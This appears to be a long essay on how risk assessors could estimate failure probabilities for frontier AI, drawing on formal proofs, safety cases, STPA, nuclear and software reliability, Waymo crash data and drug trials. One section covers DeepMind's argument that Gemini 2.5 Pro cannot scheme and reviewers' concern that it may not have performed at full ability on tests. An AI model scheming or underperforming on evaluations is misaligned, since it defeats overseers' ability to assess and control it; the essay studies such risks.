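The method also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes in the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof and a higher guarantee, so an explanation that merely sounds convincing would do badly.

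The main obstacle was the small, irregular effects that the explanation could not account for. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all shift the result in the same direction. If there are 100 such effects and each can shift the result by 0.01 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 1. If their directions are independent, the typical shift is only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The gap widens with the number of effects, so a proof about a large network may guarantee almost nothing even if the network works well. The paper suggests replacing the worst case with a typical case. That would probably give much more useful numbers, but it means returning to a heuristic argument, which could be wrong if the effects are not independent.

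### Proofs about consequences

Even a perfect proof about a network's outputs wouldn't tell an assessor how much harm they cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to cover the consequences as well. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
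- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not

For the shop, the specification might be that at most one refund in 10,000 goes to a customer who is owed nothing. The world model would have to describe what customers are owed, what they might claim, and how the payment system responds. If it assumed that every customer had one account, and a fraudster opened ten, the shop would lose money even though the proof was valid. The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is, and checking that takes observation and judgement, as it does for a fault tree.

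Bengio and other colleagues have proposed a related scheme that doesn't depend on a single world model. Each time the AI system is about to act, a separate program calculates a bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Suppose an assistant is about to pay an invoice. The program assigns a 90% probability to the hypothesis that the invoice is genuine, in which case paying it causes harm once in 1,000 times. It assigns 10% to the hypothesis that the invoice is forged, in which case paying it causes harm nine times in ten. The average probability of harm is about 9%, but the program uses the probability under the worst hypothesis that is still plausible, which is 90%, and blocks the payment.

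This caution is useful because nobody knows which hypothesis is true, but a program that acts on every plausible suspicion will also block many harmless payments. The bound holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the program includes, so an incomplete list is a problem here too. The results are theoretical so far, and how to build a practical guardrail from them is still an open problem. No one has produced a guarantee of either kind for a frontier model in open-ended use.

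### Cheaper proofs

In 2026, AI systems began to prove major mathematical theorems with a computer checking every step, which suggests that the labour of writing proofs may soon matter much less. An AI system could similarly propose thousands of explanations for a small network and keep those that gave the best guarantees. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to speed that up. If the main obstacle to explaining the 432-parameter network is the amount of work involved, that obstacle may not last long.

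Some obstacles would remain even if proofs took no effort to produce. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights in this way, no feasible amount of automated analysis of the finished weights would recover it. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training. An outside assessor who received only the finished model might be unable to repeat that analysis.

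"Harm" also lacks an exact definition, unlike "prime number". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that methods for explaining and controlling models do not directly address the problem of specifying what people want from them. Wu and Hilton suggest working around this by asking GPT-4 whether a model's code contains any bugs, and defining "the model writes buggy code" as the cases in which GPT-4 answers yes. That definition is exact enough for a calculation, but the result is the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, and a more capable model might write harmful code that GPT-4 would miss.

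No theorem can supply the distribution of inputs either. Someone has to measure, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. ARC's researchers accept sampling for this purpose because, they argue, training may have shaped a model to look safe but has not shaped the world that way. This is reasonable for ordinary users but doesn't work for attackers, who choose their inputs to exploit the model's weaknesses.

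As proofs become easier to produce, they are likely to help sooner with the conventional code around a model than with the model itself, because exact specifications are easier to write for that code. The shop could require that no customer account receive more than $500 in refunds in a day, which would also stop the model from splitting a $900 refund in two. An AI system could then write a computer-checkable proof that the payment software always enforces the limit. The shop would still need trials or records to estimate how many customers will talk the model into a $400 refund, and how many accounts each of them will open.

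## The view that safety should be argued without a single failure probability

Suppose the shop now has a proof that its payment software enforces the refund limit, test results for its model, and someone's guess at how many fraudsters will open extra accounts. An analyst could combine these into one figure, such as a 2% chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year. The owner couldn't tell from that figure that the proof is solid and the fraud estimate is a guess. Some safety engineers would therefore give the owner the whole argument, with its weak points marked.

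A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their policies for frontier models. A safety case can contain probabilities, and its evidence can include a probabilistic risk assessment. Supporters of this view object only to basing the decision on a single combined failure probability.

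### A claim, its evidence and its defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as something that establishes facts, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. Many safety cases also list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example about new types of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to notice them and switch the model off quickly. In simplified form, that part of the argument is:

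- Claim: the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within 7 days.
  - Sub-claim: monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day.
    - Defeater: attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices.
  - Sub-claim: staff revise the safety case within 5 days of detecting the attack.
  - Sub-claim: staff take the model offline within 1 day of finding that it is no longer safe.
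    - Evidence: a successful test of the emergency procedure.
    - Defeater: the company may not follow the procedure under pressure.
  - Side-claim: the three steps follow one another without delay.

The side-claim is easy to overlook, but the three steps already take up all seven days, so losing one weekend would make the argument fail.

The defeater about the emergency procedure is that a successful drill may not show what managers will do when a shutdown would cost them money. A risk model might reduce this doubt to an 80% chance that staff switch the model off in time. The safety case keeps the reason they might not, so the company can address it, for example by letting the security team shut the model down without asking anyone.

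### Multiplying confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues assessed their example with Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The people making the argument first ensure that its steps are logically valid and its evidence is strong. Then they and outside critics look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to resolve each one. Finally, they record any small doubts that remain, and someone decides whether to accept them. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. By that rule, the seven-day claim has no support yet.

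The method also involves measuring how much each piece of evidence adds. One measure is log[P(C|E) / P(C)], which compares the probability of a claim C after seeing evidence E with its probability before. If an engineer was 90% sure that the emergency procedure would work and is 92% sure after the drill, the drill added very little, even though 92% is high. Like a likelihood ratio, this measure separates the weight of the evidence from what the assessor already believed.

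Assurance 2.0 assigns an overall probability only to arguments that have passed these checks. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated one anyway, with invented inputs, to examine the arithmetic. They gave the evidence for the three sub-claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. Each piece of evidence also depends on a side-claim, for example that the drill was realistic, and the three steps depend on a fourth, the one about delay. Including these side-claims lowered the result to about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. By that method, the doubts came to more than 100%, which left no confidence.

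The argument has seven parts: three links from evidence to sub-claim and four side-claims. If all seven are equally certain and independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Every part must be 99.3% certain. A full safety case is much larger. If it had 70 parts, each would have to be 99.93% certain. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of what a company's managers would do in a crisis.

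But some of this drop in confidence comes from the method, not the system. Splitting one vague claim into five precise ones probably improves an argument, yet multiplication will usually lower its score. The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose each of seven parts is 95% certain. Confidence in the whole is 65% if no two parts can be wrong together, 70% if their errors are independent, and 95% if they are all wrong in the same circumstances. The three steps in the example might all rely on the same staff and budget, so their errors probably overlap. A second argument for the same claim can raise confidence, but as with the backup pumps, a shared mistake would remove most of that benefit.

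Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them for comparisons. In the example, raising confidence in the monitoring from 60% to 90% would increase the total by half, while raising confidence in the five-day revision from 90% to 99% would increase it by only a tenth, so the developer should work on monitoring first. However, Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive opinion.

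The remaining doubts are still hard to judge when a safety argument leaves out the numbers. The developer in the example relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new types of attack. For the same reason, nobody can say how much damage an attack would do if the monitoring missed it, so a manager who accepts that possibility doesn't know how large the risk is.

### A published argument about scheming

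In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The first main premise was that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. The second was that tests indicated Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

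Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the stronger claim that it lacks them in deployment. The range of tasks was narrow, the tests were less independent than their number suggested, and a deployed model might have tools or memory that the tested one lacked. DeepMind also had not shown that Gemini was performing as well as it could on the tests.

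Weak support for the claim that Gemini cannot scheme is not evidence that it can. The grades are also the reviewers' judgement. They chose verbal grades over likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the results apply to real use.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders, which lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure involved concealment. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeded it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK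 alone. The CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight does not always stop a single bad change from causing severe harm. The reviewers could not have challenged this premise if DeepMind had published only a probability.

The reviewers had to set their own threshold because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". DeepMind also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and the reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

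### Testing the person who decides

Even a sound argument does little good if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Approvers are becoming more likely to lack that understanding because a language model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposed requiring decision-makers to demonstrate their understanding.

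The decision-maker would sign a statement that begins "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of an alternative. The decision-maker has to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would respond to a change, challenge it and revise it. An assessor might ask the shop's owner how the safety argument would change if the refund limit rose from $500 to $2,000, or give the owner a machine-written summary with a hidden flaw and see whether they find it.

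Decision-makers may rely on experts for parts of the safety argument they can't follow, but they must say why that trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know why a model writes a line of code if other checks would catch a dangerous one. If no other check would catch it, that lack of understanding is a reason not to deploy the model.

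Two trials tested the proposal. In the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing the staff of an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. The company wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to build on DeepMind's argument, but that argument relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also covered only severe harm, while the company wanted to keep any loss below $10 million. The team could not justify general use of the agent, so it limited the agent to product development and added controls. Eventually the team switched from deciding whether to deploy the agent to deciding whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

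The team designed tests of understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial doesn't show that managers who pass the tests make better decisions. It does show that the method can make people change a plan. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of an argument they had helped to write.

In the second trial, the team considered the argument that artificial superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The team only sketched how its method would apply and wrote no statement of understanding. No superintelligence exists to test, so most of the evidence has to support theories and analogies. The team therefore thought more of the effort should go into checking whether the simplifications in those theories are close enough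 to the truth.

### Looking for hazards without estimating them

A safety case addresses only the hazards that someone has thought of. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find more of them. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because people and machines give each other the wrong instructions or lack the information to give the right ones. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

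1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.
4. Work out what could bring each of these about.

For example, the shop's manager can switch off the refund model. The manager might fail to switch it off during a fraud, switch it off when nothing is wrong, act too late, or turn it back on too soon. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for the causes of these errors. Perhaps the manager's screen lists only attempted refunds above $500, so a $900 refund split in two never appears on it. The analyst can find this gap without knowing anything about the model's weights.

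Mylius applied STPA to an AI company whose research agent might leak confidential code. In one scenario, staff notice an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish the research, and the security team has no authority to overrule them. An existing safety case sketch for the same setting had left such factors implicit, but it was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show that STPA finds more than another careful method would. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents, which the analysis would probably have prevented if done earlier. That is encouraging, but the pilot dealt with the reliability of online services, and the engineers judged in hindsight what the analysis would have prevented.

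Some methods reduce risk from hazards that nobody has identified. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider PRA impractical for systems built on language models, because attackers adapt and analysts cannot list every outcome. They point instead to a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. The strategies fall into five groups: robust design, detection and response, formal procedures, defences against adversaries, and long-term planning.

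Engineers build lifts to carry more than their stated load, which protects passengers even if someone has miscalculated the load. The shop could cap its refunds at $5,000 a day, which would limit the loss even from a kind of fraud that nobody has imagined. It could also use a checkride, in which an experienced operator watches a new one before letting them work alone. For the first month, the model would recommend refunds and a clerk would have to approve them. More generally, engineers often place a component they do not trust inside a system whose trusted parts limit the harm that component can do.

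The catalogue also contains fault trees and event trees, which are useful without numbers. A fault tree can show that one power supply feeds every safeguard, and an engineer can fix that without knowing how often the supply fails.

In a trial on a system that sometimes invented answers, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The developers had already considered or used another 31%. The catalogue can therefore suggest ideas, but these figures don't measure how many invented answers the ideas would prevent. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safeguards add cost and can create new kinds of failure, as at Three Mile Island. An organisation that can't afford every strategy has to judge which ones reduce the risk most, and that takes at least a rough estimate. Gutfraind and Bier themselves expect risk managers to use more probabilities as data accumulate.

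### Documents that persuade

A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to write a convincing safety case even if the model is unsafe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

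Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases but criticise the way AI researchers have used them. To show that an engine is safe, aircraft engineers make design choices that reduce the chance of harm, record those choices, and use tests, such as firing birds into the engine, as one step among many. Most AI safety cases so far have started after the model was finished and argued that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues would start with the choice of training data and continue until the model is retired. They also find the hazard analysis weak. Some AI safety cases count only harm that kills thousands of people or does billions of dollars of damage, which leaves it unclear when a known fault in a model becomes a hazard.

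This criticism seems right about what is missing, but the comparison with engines is limited because engineers know fairly well how a thicker blade affects an engine. If nobody knows how a change in training affected a model's behaviour, a careful record of that change is weak evidence of safety, though it would still help investigators after an accident.

The best protection against a one-sided document is probably a critic who wants to prove it wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the developer and the critic to opposing lawyers and cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. The review of DeepMind's argument shows that outsiders can find serious gaps even with little help from the developer. But one round of review took about four person-months and was possible only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

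### Arguments and risk limits

Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. If a safety case ends with "the risk is acceptable" rather than a probability, the regulator can't tell whether the system meets that limit. The regulator also can't rank two models by counting the unresolved doubts about each, because one doubt may matter more than ten others.

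One answer is to include the probability in the claim. The developer would argue that the chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and a reviewer would separately judge how well the evidence supports that. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast, where the chance of rain is separate from the forecaster's record.

The two still have to come together in the decision. If a regulator is 95% confident in the argument and has no idea how dangerous the model is if the argument is wrong, the chance of an accident could be as high as

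0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

That is 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. If separate evidence showed that a failed argument would still leave at most a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, the total would fall to about 6 in 10,000. When the limit is very small, a safety case therefore has to show what happens if its reasoning is wrong.

A safety argument can also include a number without justifying it. The team in the robot trial set itself a target of 1 in 10,000 but never derived that figure, and it later listed this gap among the defeaters of its own argument.

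A developer can sometimes avoid an absolute limit by arguing that the new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues describe this argument as common for AI. The shop could compare its model's improper refunds with those of its clerks. The argument works only if the old system was acceptable and did the same job, and a model that gives attackers new abilities has no such predecessor.

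British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard does not need a fixed risk limit, and Feakins and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI. But an operator who decides a safeguard costs too much has still estimated, at least implicitly, how much harm it would prevent.

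## Do established risk assessments already include parts nobody understands?

Since the 1970s, nuclear analysts have assigned failure probabilities to control room operators, even though nobody fully understands how the human brain works. No theory of the brain predicts how often an operator will misread an alarm in an accident that has never happened. This practice challenges the argument that a failure probability needs either records of separate parts or a theory of the whole. Safety software, self-driving cars and medicines also test that argument.

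### Operators in the control room

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that estimates how often people will fail at a task. Many of its methods start from a base error rate for the type of task and adjust it for the conditions. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, uses base error rates of 1 in 100 for working out what is wrong and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known response. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including stress, complexity, training and the time available.

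Suppose a tube breaks in one of a reactor's steam generators, and the crew must work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. An analyst judges that stress is high (a factor of 2), that the diagnosis is moderately complex (another factor of 2), and that everything else is normal:

- wrong diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04
- mistake in carrying out the response: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The total is about 0.042, or 1 in 24. A second analyst might think that the crew would have barely enough time for the diagnosis, which adds a factor of 10. When three or more conditions are bad, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

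0.01 × 40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) ≈ 0.29

A single judgement about time has raised the estimate about sevenfold.

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, compared analysts' predictions of how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks with the performance of real crews. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with two simulated accidents, a broken steam generator tube and a loss of water supply to the steam generators, in a research control room in Halden, Norway. The study assessed 14 sets of predictions, including two from separate teams that both used SPAR-H.

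According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, and the results spread over nearly three orders of magnitude. For example, if a plant needs its operators' help once in 100 years and estimates of their error probability range from 0.001 to 1, the estimated frequency of crew failure ranges from once in 100,000 years to once in 100 years. The predictions also depended heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods gave them little clear guidance.

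Fourteen crews are also too few to confirm an error probability such as 1 in 1,000. Even if all 14 succeed at a task, the true error rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Simulator runs can still show which tasks are hard.

So a PRA can include a component that nobody understands, though the resulting estimate may not be good. Analysts still have reason to include human operators, because leaving them out would amount to assuming that they never fail. Even a rough estimate can show that a plant relies too heavily on operators diagnosing a problem quickly, and its designers might then automate the diagnosis.

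Language models are easier to test than reactor crews, because a developer can run a model on the same task 100,000 times. But analysts know many of the conditions that make people unreliable, and can expect next year's operators to respond to stress much as this year's do. Nobody has a comparable list of such conditions for language models, and a list that worked for one model might not work for the next.

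### Software that engineers can read

By contrast, engineers can read every line of conventional safety software. If understanding the parts were enough to justify a very low failure probability, it should be enough for this software.

Aviation rules required some equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered four kinds of evidence that software could meet such a target: the trend in failures as developers fix faults, tests of the finished program, calculations about redundant designs, and good engineering practice. They argued that each supported only a limited claim. Combining them helped, but the result often still fell short of the target by several orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year from testing times alone.

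In their 2011 review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that this was still true. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation and the judging of results could be trusted. They also said they had never set a general limit on the reliability that anyone could support a claim for, although others had often cited them as setting it at 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code and to a vast air traffic control system.

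The problem arose in a British licensing dispute. In 2009, EDF and AREVA were seeking approval for a reactor design called the UK EPR. Littlewood and Strigini write that its protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, could have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing when needed. That was a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B, a British reactor from about 20 years earlier.

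*Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces this figure to the developers' own risk assessment, not to the regulator. The developers claimed 1 failure in 100,000 demands for one computer system and 1 in 10,000 for another, and multiplying the two gives one in a billion. HSE thought these claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear standards and guidance normally allowed no claim better than 1 in 10,000 for a computer-based system. HSE also questioned whether the two systems were independent, since the same company had originally developed both and the design connected them closely.

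When the developers tried more modest figures, the estimated risk of the whole plant approached or exceeded the regulator's limits, so their design in effect depended on a number they could not justify.

Sizewell B avoided this problem. Its main computer system needed to achieve a failure probability of only 1 in 10,000, and a second system built from simpler, non-computer hardware supplied the rest of the required reliability. HSE suggested a similar backup for the UK EPR. EDF and AREVA proposed to add one and to claim lower reliability for the computers, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later reviewed a version of their PRA that included the backup. Access to the code had not settled the matter. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, ONR still asked for more independent checks of the protection software and of the compiler, the program that translates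 it into machine instructions.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that evidence about the code, such as careful design and mathematical checks, is better used to support the claim that a program has no faults at all. This evidence doesn't show whether a program fails once in 10,000 demands or once in 100,000. The probability that a program has no faults is its probability of perfection. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands will almost certainly fail at some point in 100,000.

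This is most useful when a simple program backs up a complicated one. Normally, nobody can just multiply two programs' failure rates, because a difficult demand may defeat both. But no demand is difficult for a perfect program. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which the complicated program fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup failed every time the main program did, the chance that both fail would be one in a million. The assessor must still add the chance of a mistake that affects both, such as a misunderstood requirement. If that is 1 in 100,000, the total is

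0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

About nine tenths of this comes from the shared mistake. The estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is also largely a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

A frontier model could replace the complicated program in this arrangement, but not the simple one, because nobody currently has grounds for believing that the model is free of faults. A short, readable program can have a high probability of perfection, and the few lines of code that check the shop's refunds might qualify. The opacity of AI models can't be the only obstacle to showing very low failure rates, though, since readable programs face the same limits on testing.

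### Cars with learned components

Self-driving cars use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do. Their developers can't fully explain these networks, so the public evidence on how safely the cars drive comes mainly from counting crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. It compares them with human-driven vehicles of the same types, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo's cars had a 96% lower rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. They did not have a significantly higher rate of any of the 11 types of crash examined.

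That study relied on Waymo's own researchers, but an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people don't report around half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them. Their judgment is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against the cars.

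Injury figures also need correcting for driverless cars that crash with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as injuries. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

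By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. It says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. It would have to drive farther if it had one, regardless of who was at fault.

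These crash rates also apply only to particular cars in particular places. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. The same data included 41 driverless crashes by the company Cruise that people might have reported, but nobody could compare Cruise's rate with Waymo's because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage. Driving is also riskier at night, and *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used new mileage data to allow for this. Crash counts also leave out other failures. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions cars that passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles.

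Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software. A strict assessor of safety software would restart the count after every update, since a small change in code can cause a large change in behaviour. But earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, and the latest finds 68%, so the updates do not seem to have made the cars much worse. These results are better evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its software than about any one version. They also come from cars already on the road, and Waymo relies on a safety case before it releases a new version.

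### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Medicines, the counterexample that Grace, Young and Hart mentioned, can reach patients before anyone knows how they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Santos, Ursu and colleagues note in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* that a drug's target (the molecule in the body that it acts on) is often poorly defined in the literature, even for drugs already on sale.

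Some drug discovery methods don't require researchers to know a drug's target, the molecule it acts on. *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), which examined 259 medicines that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, describes phenotypic screening as one such method. In this method, researchers look for a useful effect on cells or animals and may identify the target only later.

The numbers come from trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the medicine and which receive something else. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the medicine probably caused the difference. This reasoning holds even if nobody knows how the medicine works.

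A drug trial, like any short run of tests, can miss a rare failure. If a medicine seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it will probably reveal no cases, but about 100 people will be seriously harmed once a million take it. Trials can also miss a modest increase in a common illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

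Medicines are at least partly understood, though, because chemists know their structure. Researchers usually test a drug on animals and then raise the dose gradually in people. Regulators approve it for stated conditions and doses, and doctors can stop the treatment if a patient reacts badly.

### What frontier models may lack

The four cases had advantages that helped assessors to obtain a number or to live with a poor one. No case had all of them, and frontier models have some of them in part:

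- **A narrow task.** A reactor protection system has to decide when to shut the reactor down, and Waymo's cars stayed off freeways during both studies. People can ask a frontier model for almost anything, although a company can limit it to one job, such as handling refunds.
- **A long record.** A chatbot with a billion requests a day handles as many requests in seven hours as Waymo's cars have driven miles. But most of those requests reveal little about whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and a new model has no record at all.
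- **Stable behaviour.** Every tablet of a medicine contains the same molecule, and human nature changes slowly. A model's weights also stay the same between updates, but its behaviour may change with a new tool or a longer task, and attackers actively look for inputs that make it fail.
- **Limited harm.** A car crash happens in one place, and a bad reaction to a medicine harms one patient at a time. A reactor accident can spread much further, which is one reason its assessors need such low probabilities. Copies of a frontier model share the same faults, so one fault could cause harm in many places at once.

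Limited harm also makes it possible to measure a failure rate. The comparison by Teoh and colleagues depends on 64 crashes, most of which injured nobody. A city can tolerate that many crashes while researchers learn how safe the cars are, but nobody could accept even one catastrophe to measure a model's failure rate.

### Which versions of the premise survive

Researchers can sometimes defend a failure probability for a system without understanding its parts. They calculate failure rates for cars from miles driven and for medicines from patients treated, and can defend those rates without a theory of how the car's neural network or the drug works. A company could measure a frontier model's failure rate in the same way if it gave the model one repetitive task and could detect and correct its mistakes cheaply.

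Without understanding a system, nobody can show before its use that a serious failure is extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini's work suggests that even understanding a complicated system may not be enough. But for simple software, understanding provides evidence that the software has no faults, and no practical amount of testing could replace that evidence.

Understanding a system also matters when an assessor applies a failure rate to conditions other than those in which it was measured. Waymo's results in Phoenix don't establish how its cars will perform in snow, and a trial on adults doesn't settle the right dose for a child. The assessor needs a reason to expect similar behaviour, and knowing how the system works would be a good one. Both difficulties apply to estimating catastrophic risk from a new frontier model, because the acceptable probability is very low and the model has no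 record of use under the conditions the estimate must cover.

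## How much interpretability can now tell a risk assessor

If researchers knew why the shop's model grants refunds, they could predict whether it would treat a new kind of customer differently. Mechanistic interpretability aims at knowledge of this kind. To use it in a reliability analysis, an assessor would need:

- a nearly complete inventory of the mechanisms in the model that could contribute to the harm
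- a tested link between each mechanism and the model's behaviour
- a known error rate for the explanations themselves
- a reason to think the explanations still hold after the developer updates the model

Engineers have roughly this much for a pump.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Fazl Barez and colleagues, reviews progress in interpretability research. Many studies in the field assume that understanding a model makes it safer, which the survey describes as largely untested.

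### A dictionary of features

The natural parts list for a language model would be its neurons, the individual units inside each layer. For years most researchers thought neurons made poor parts, because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. So they looked for better parts with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder:

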